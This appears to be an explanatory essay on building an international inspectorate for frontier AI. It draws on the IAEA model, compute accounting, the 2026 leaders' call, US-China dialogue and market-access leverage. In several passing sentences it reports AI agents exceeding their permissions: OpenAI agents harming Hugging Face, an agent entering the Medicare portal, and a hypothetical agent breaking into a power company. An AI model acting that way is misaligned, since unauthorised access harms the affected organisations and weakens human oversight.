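Fortune (2026) reports that staff from several AI companies also asked the US government in July to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

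### How the IAEA checks a country

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declaration. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and calculate

missing material = starting stock + arrivals − departures − final stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 50 kg and has 88 kg left, then 2 kg is missing. That could be a harmless measurement error, and it is less than the 8 kg that the IAEA uses as the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. But at a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved anything. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors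 more power to look for undeclared work.

When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board of 35 states can refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) uses its veto.

The same accounting would work for computing power, with similar problems. A registered site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 7.7×10²⁵ operations in 90 days at full speed. Even if inspectors accounted for all but 1.3% of these, the rest would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty. Real chips spend much of their time below full speed, so the uncertainty would usually be larger. Inspectors would therefore have to examine individual jobs as well as the totals.

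But inspectors can't use accounting to keep track of a finished model. A thief can copy its weights and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole plutonium.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | States list their material and plants | States list chips, data centres and large training runs | Copying a model changes none of the totals |
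| Inspect | IAEA staff take measurements and samples | Inspectors read logs, rerun work and test models | Forbidden and permitted work can look alike |
| Respond | The Security Council decides | The Council or the treaty's members decide | The United States and China can veto Council action |
| Reward | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Access to advanced AI | A country that has received the weights can keep them after it leaves |

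Governments could pass laws that make AI companies admit inspectors to their data centres, as they have for the private utilities that run many of the reactors the IAEA inspects. AI companies would worry about their secrets more than utilities do, especially if the inspector came from a rival country, but a treaty could let governments reject individual inspectors, as nuclear agreements do.

A bigger problem is that an AI agency would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers and are used to being exempt from mandatory inspections. The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers, including these two, accept its inspections only voluntarily and can exclude sites they consider important to national security.

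### One inspection that worked and one that didn't

In 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. IAEA inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, compared them with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that South Africa had kept any back. The inspectors succeeded because the government stood to gain from being believed and so opened its records and sites to them.

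A cooperative AI company could open its records as well, and inspectors could probably confirm that it had stopped a training run. They would find it much harder to confirm that it had deleted a dangerous model, because one employee might have kept a copy on a few drives.

North Korea shows what can happen when a state resists inspection. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples taken by inspectors showed that it had done so several times. When they asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb.

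Inspectors caught North Korea's lie within months, using traces of material, but the discovery made little difference. The Security Council took a year from the country's declaration to pass a resolution asking it to comply. An AI agency would have less time, because a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's banned level in about 12 days.

A treaty could bypass the Council by fixing the penalties in advance. For example, it might require members to stop selling chips to any state that refused an inspection, with no vote needed. Like MIRI's plan to deny chips to outsiders, this would put much more pressure on chip importers than on the United States or China.

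### The leaders who want an agency

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for the following:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
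- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The statement was first signed by 22 leaders from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. It stayed open to others, and by late October supporters counted more than 30 signatories. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also backed the idea of an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

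None of the five countries with a veto was among the first signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. An institution that can only "convene states" would also be weaker than the IAEA, whose inspectors gather evidence themselves. Still, the Netherlands, a signatory, could withhold ASML's lithography machines, which frontier developers can't easily replace.

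Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes the rest of that week at the UN. On 22 September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Delangue and Altman asked for similar things even though Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents two months earlier. But governments could do all of this without letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

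Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks countries shouldn't wait for an agency. He wants each to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and shut unsafe companies out of its market.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They agreed to this during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

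The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argues that a channel would be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, since China might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. By 17 November neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's experience with OpenAI's email suggests that these details matter.

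Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". Neither account mentions any way for either country to check what the other's armed forces do.

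The dialogue has a separate schedule. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next would be on 27 November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. That comparison would be a sensible basis for an inspectorate, because inspectors can't judge a model until both governments accept the test.

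Neither government seems close to taking the next step. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has spoken more warmly of global cooperation, but mainly of sharing open-source AI with developing countries, which is hard to reconcile with controlling dangerous models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

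### Who could do the inspecting

An agency would probably have to borrow its first experts from national institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, the main American testing centre, have almost $105 million a year between them, according to Lee and Hedlin's figures in Delo. Even if the two institutes spent all of it on chips, they could buy only about 3,400 H100s at the price used earlier, while a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 59,000. Inspectors need enough chips to rerun samples of a training run and test the finished model, though not to repeat the whole run. Lee and Hedlin say it is still an open question whether any American government body should have computing power for tests of its own.

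The Super Intelligence Force could become the American contact for an international agency, since it is developing a system for reporting incidents. It couldn't act as the agency's local inspector without new powers, because it isn't a regulator.

China's government, by contrast, can order companies to cooperate and has already sent officials into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. But China has no central body for AI safety, and several ministries and commissions share the work. Delo's commentators suggest that China create something like the American task force. They also describe a framework that the developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing for open-weight models. Developers could publish "green" models in full, would release "yellow" ones in stages, and would hold back "red" ones until a review was complete. An international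 agency would need a rule like this, because inspecting an open-weight model after publication would be too late.

### Inspectors first, or a joint laboratory first?

Some campaigners consider the "CERN for AI" a distraction from an inspectorate. They argue that governments would most likely fund a new public laboratory, probably in Europe, which would trail the leading companies and do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies might help a great deal, but they think the companies would never accept it. They also believe that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement, which more research won't fix.

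Some advocates of an international agency would first set red lines, or prohibitions on all developers, and then create the agency to verify compliance. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal supported by more than 300 prominent figures, asked for the first step. Governments followed a similar order in protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to cooperate without setting any limits, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

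Supporters of a joint project can reply that inspection doesn't stop companies from racing. This is true if inspectors only check safety standards, since a company could pass every test and still hurry to build a stronger model before its rivals. It's less true if inspectors also limit how fast companies can advance, because they would then control the pace of the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from July for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, in which many companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

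But each company would still have its chips, its staff and its best model. If the treaty collapsed, the race would resume immediately, and everyone would know this while the treaty was in force. A joint project would leave fewer teams ready to restart, although a host government could seize the project's chips. The campaigners' argument also depends on their view that enforcement is the bottleneck. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, a slowdown will help only if somebody uses the time for safety research, some of which a CERN-style project could do.

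Building the inspectorate before a joint project seems better than the reverse. A joint project with a monopoly would need inspectors to look for hidden competitors, and inspectors would be useful even without a joint project. Governments could also learn from a few years of inspections whether they trust one another enough to share a laboratory.

### Using access to markets

Countries without frontier developers might be able to start without waiting for the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states use their combined markets to make AI companies accept testing before deployment and independent audits as a condition of selling there. These countries could also share testing facilities and a system for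 monitoring incidents, and agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Countries would have much more leverage if they acted together. Suppose, for illustration, that six markets each provide 5% of a developer's revenue, and that the tests and audits would cost it 12% of its revenue. A country that demanded them alone would fail, because the developer would save money by leaving. Three countries together would be worth 15% and could insist. All six would be worth 30%, so they could still insist if some dropped out. Making this demand would also be risky for the countries, because their own businesses would lose access to the best models if the developer left.

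The conditions would have to cover the whole company, not just the product. Otherwise a developer could sell a well-tested model in these countries while using a more dangerous one internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agent entered the Medicare portal. An annual audit of the whole company would deal with this, if the auditors had enough access. Conditions on market access give no leverage over a developer that publishes its weights for free, or over a government project that has nothing to sell.

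The United States might also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding its AI. The group would have some protection, because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supply things that AI chips depend on. But India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of the September call, so the coalition LaForge and Orr have in mind still had to be assembled.

### Who should decide the limits

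Somebody has to choose a threshold before inspectors can establish whether a model has crossed it. The choice isn't purely technical, because it involves deciding, for example, how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. Governments would normally negotiate it, and those with frontier developers would have the most influence.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would give the question to a citizens' assembly. Organisers would choose its members by lot, much as courts choose jurors, and pay them to hear evidence, question experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Members wouldn't have to raise money or win re-election, so companies would have fewer ways to influence them. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn from the whole world would include about 42 Americans and about 170 Chinese people. By comparison, the United States would have 52% of the equity in Forethought's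 joint project.

An assembly could still depend too much on whoever chose the experts and wrote the questions. It would also be slow, so it would be better suited to broad decisions, such as which abilities no model should have, than to deciding whether to stop a particular training run.

Governments would have to commit to its conclusions as well. In 2019 and 2020, France tried an assembly of 150 people on climate policy, which Landemore followed closely. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". The members produced 149, and he immediately rejected three. His government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of the others.
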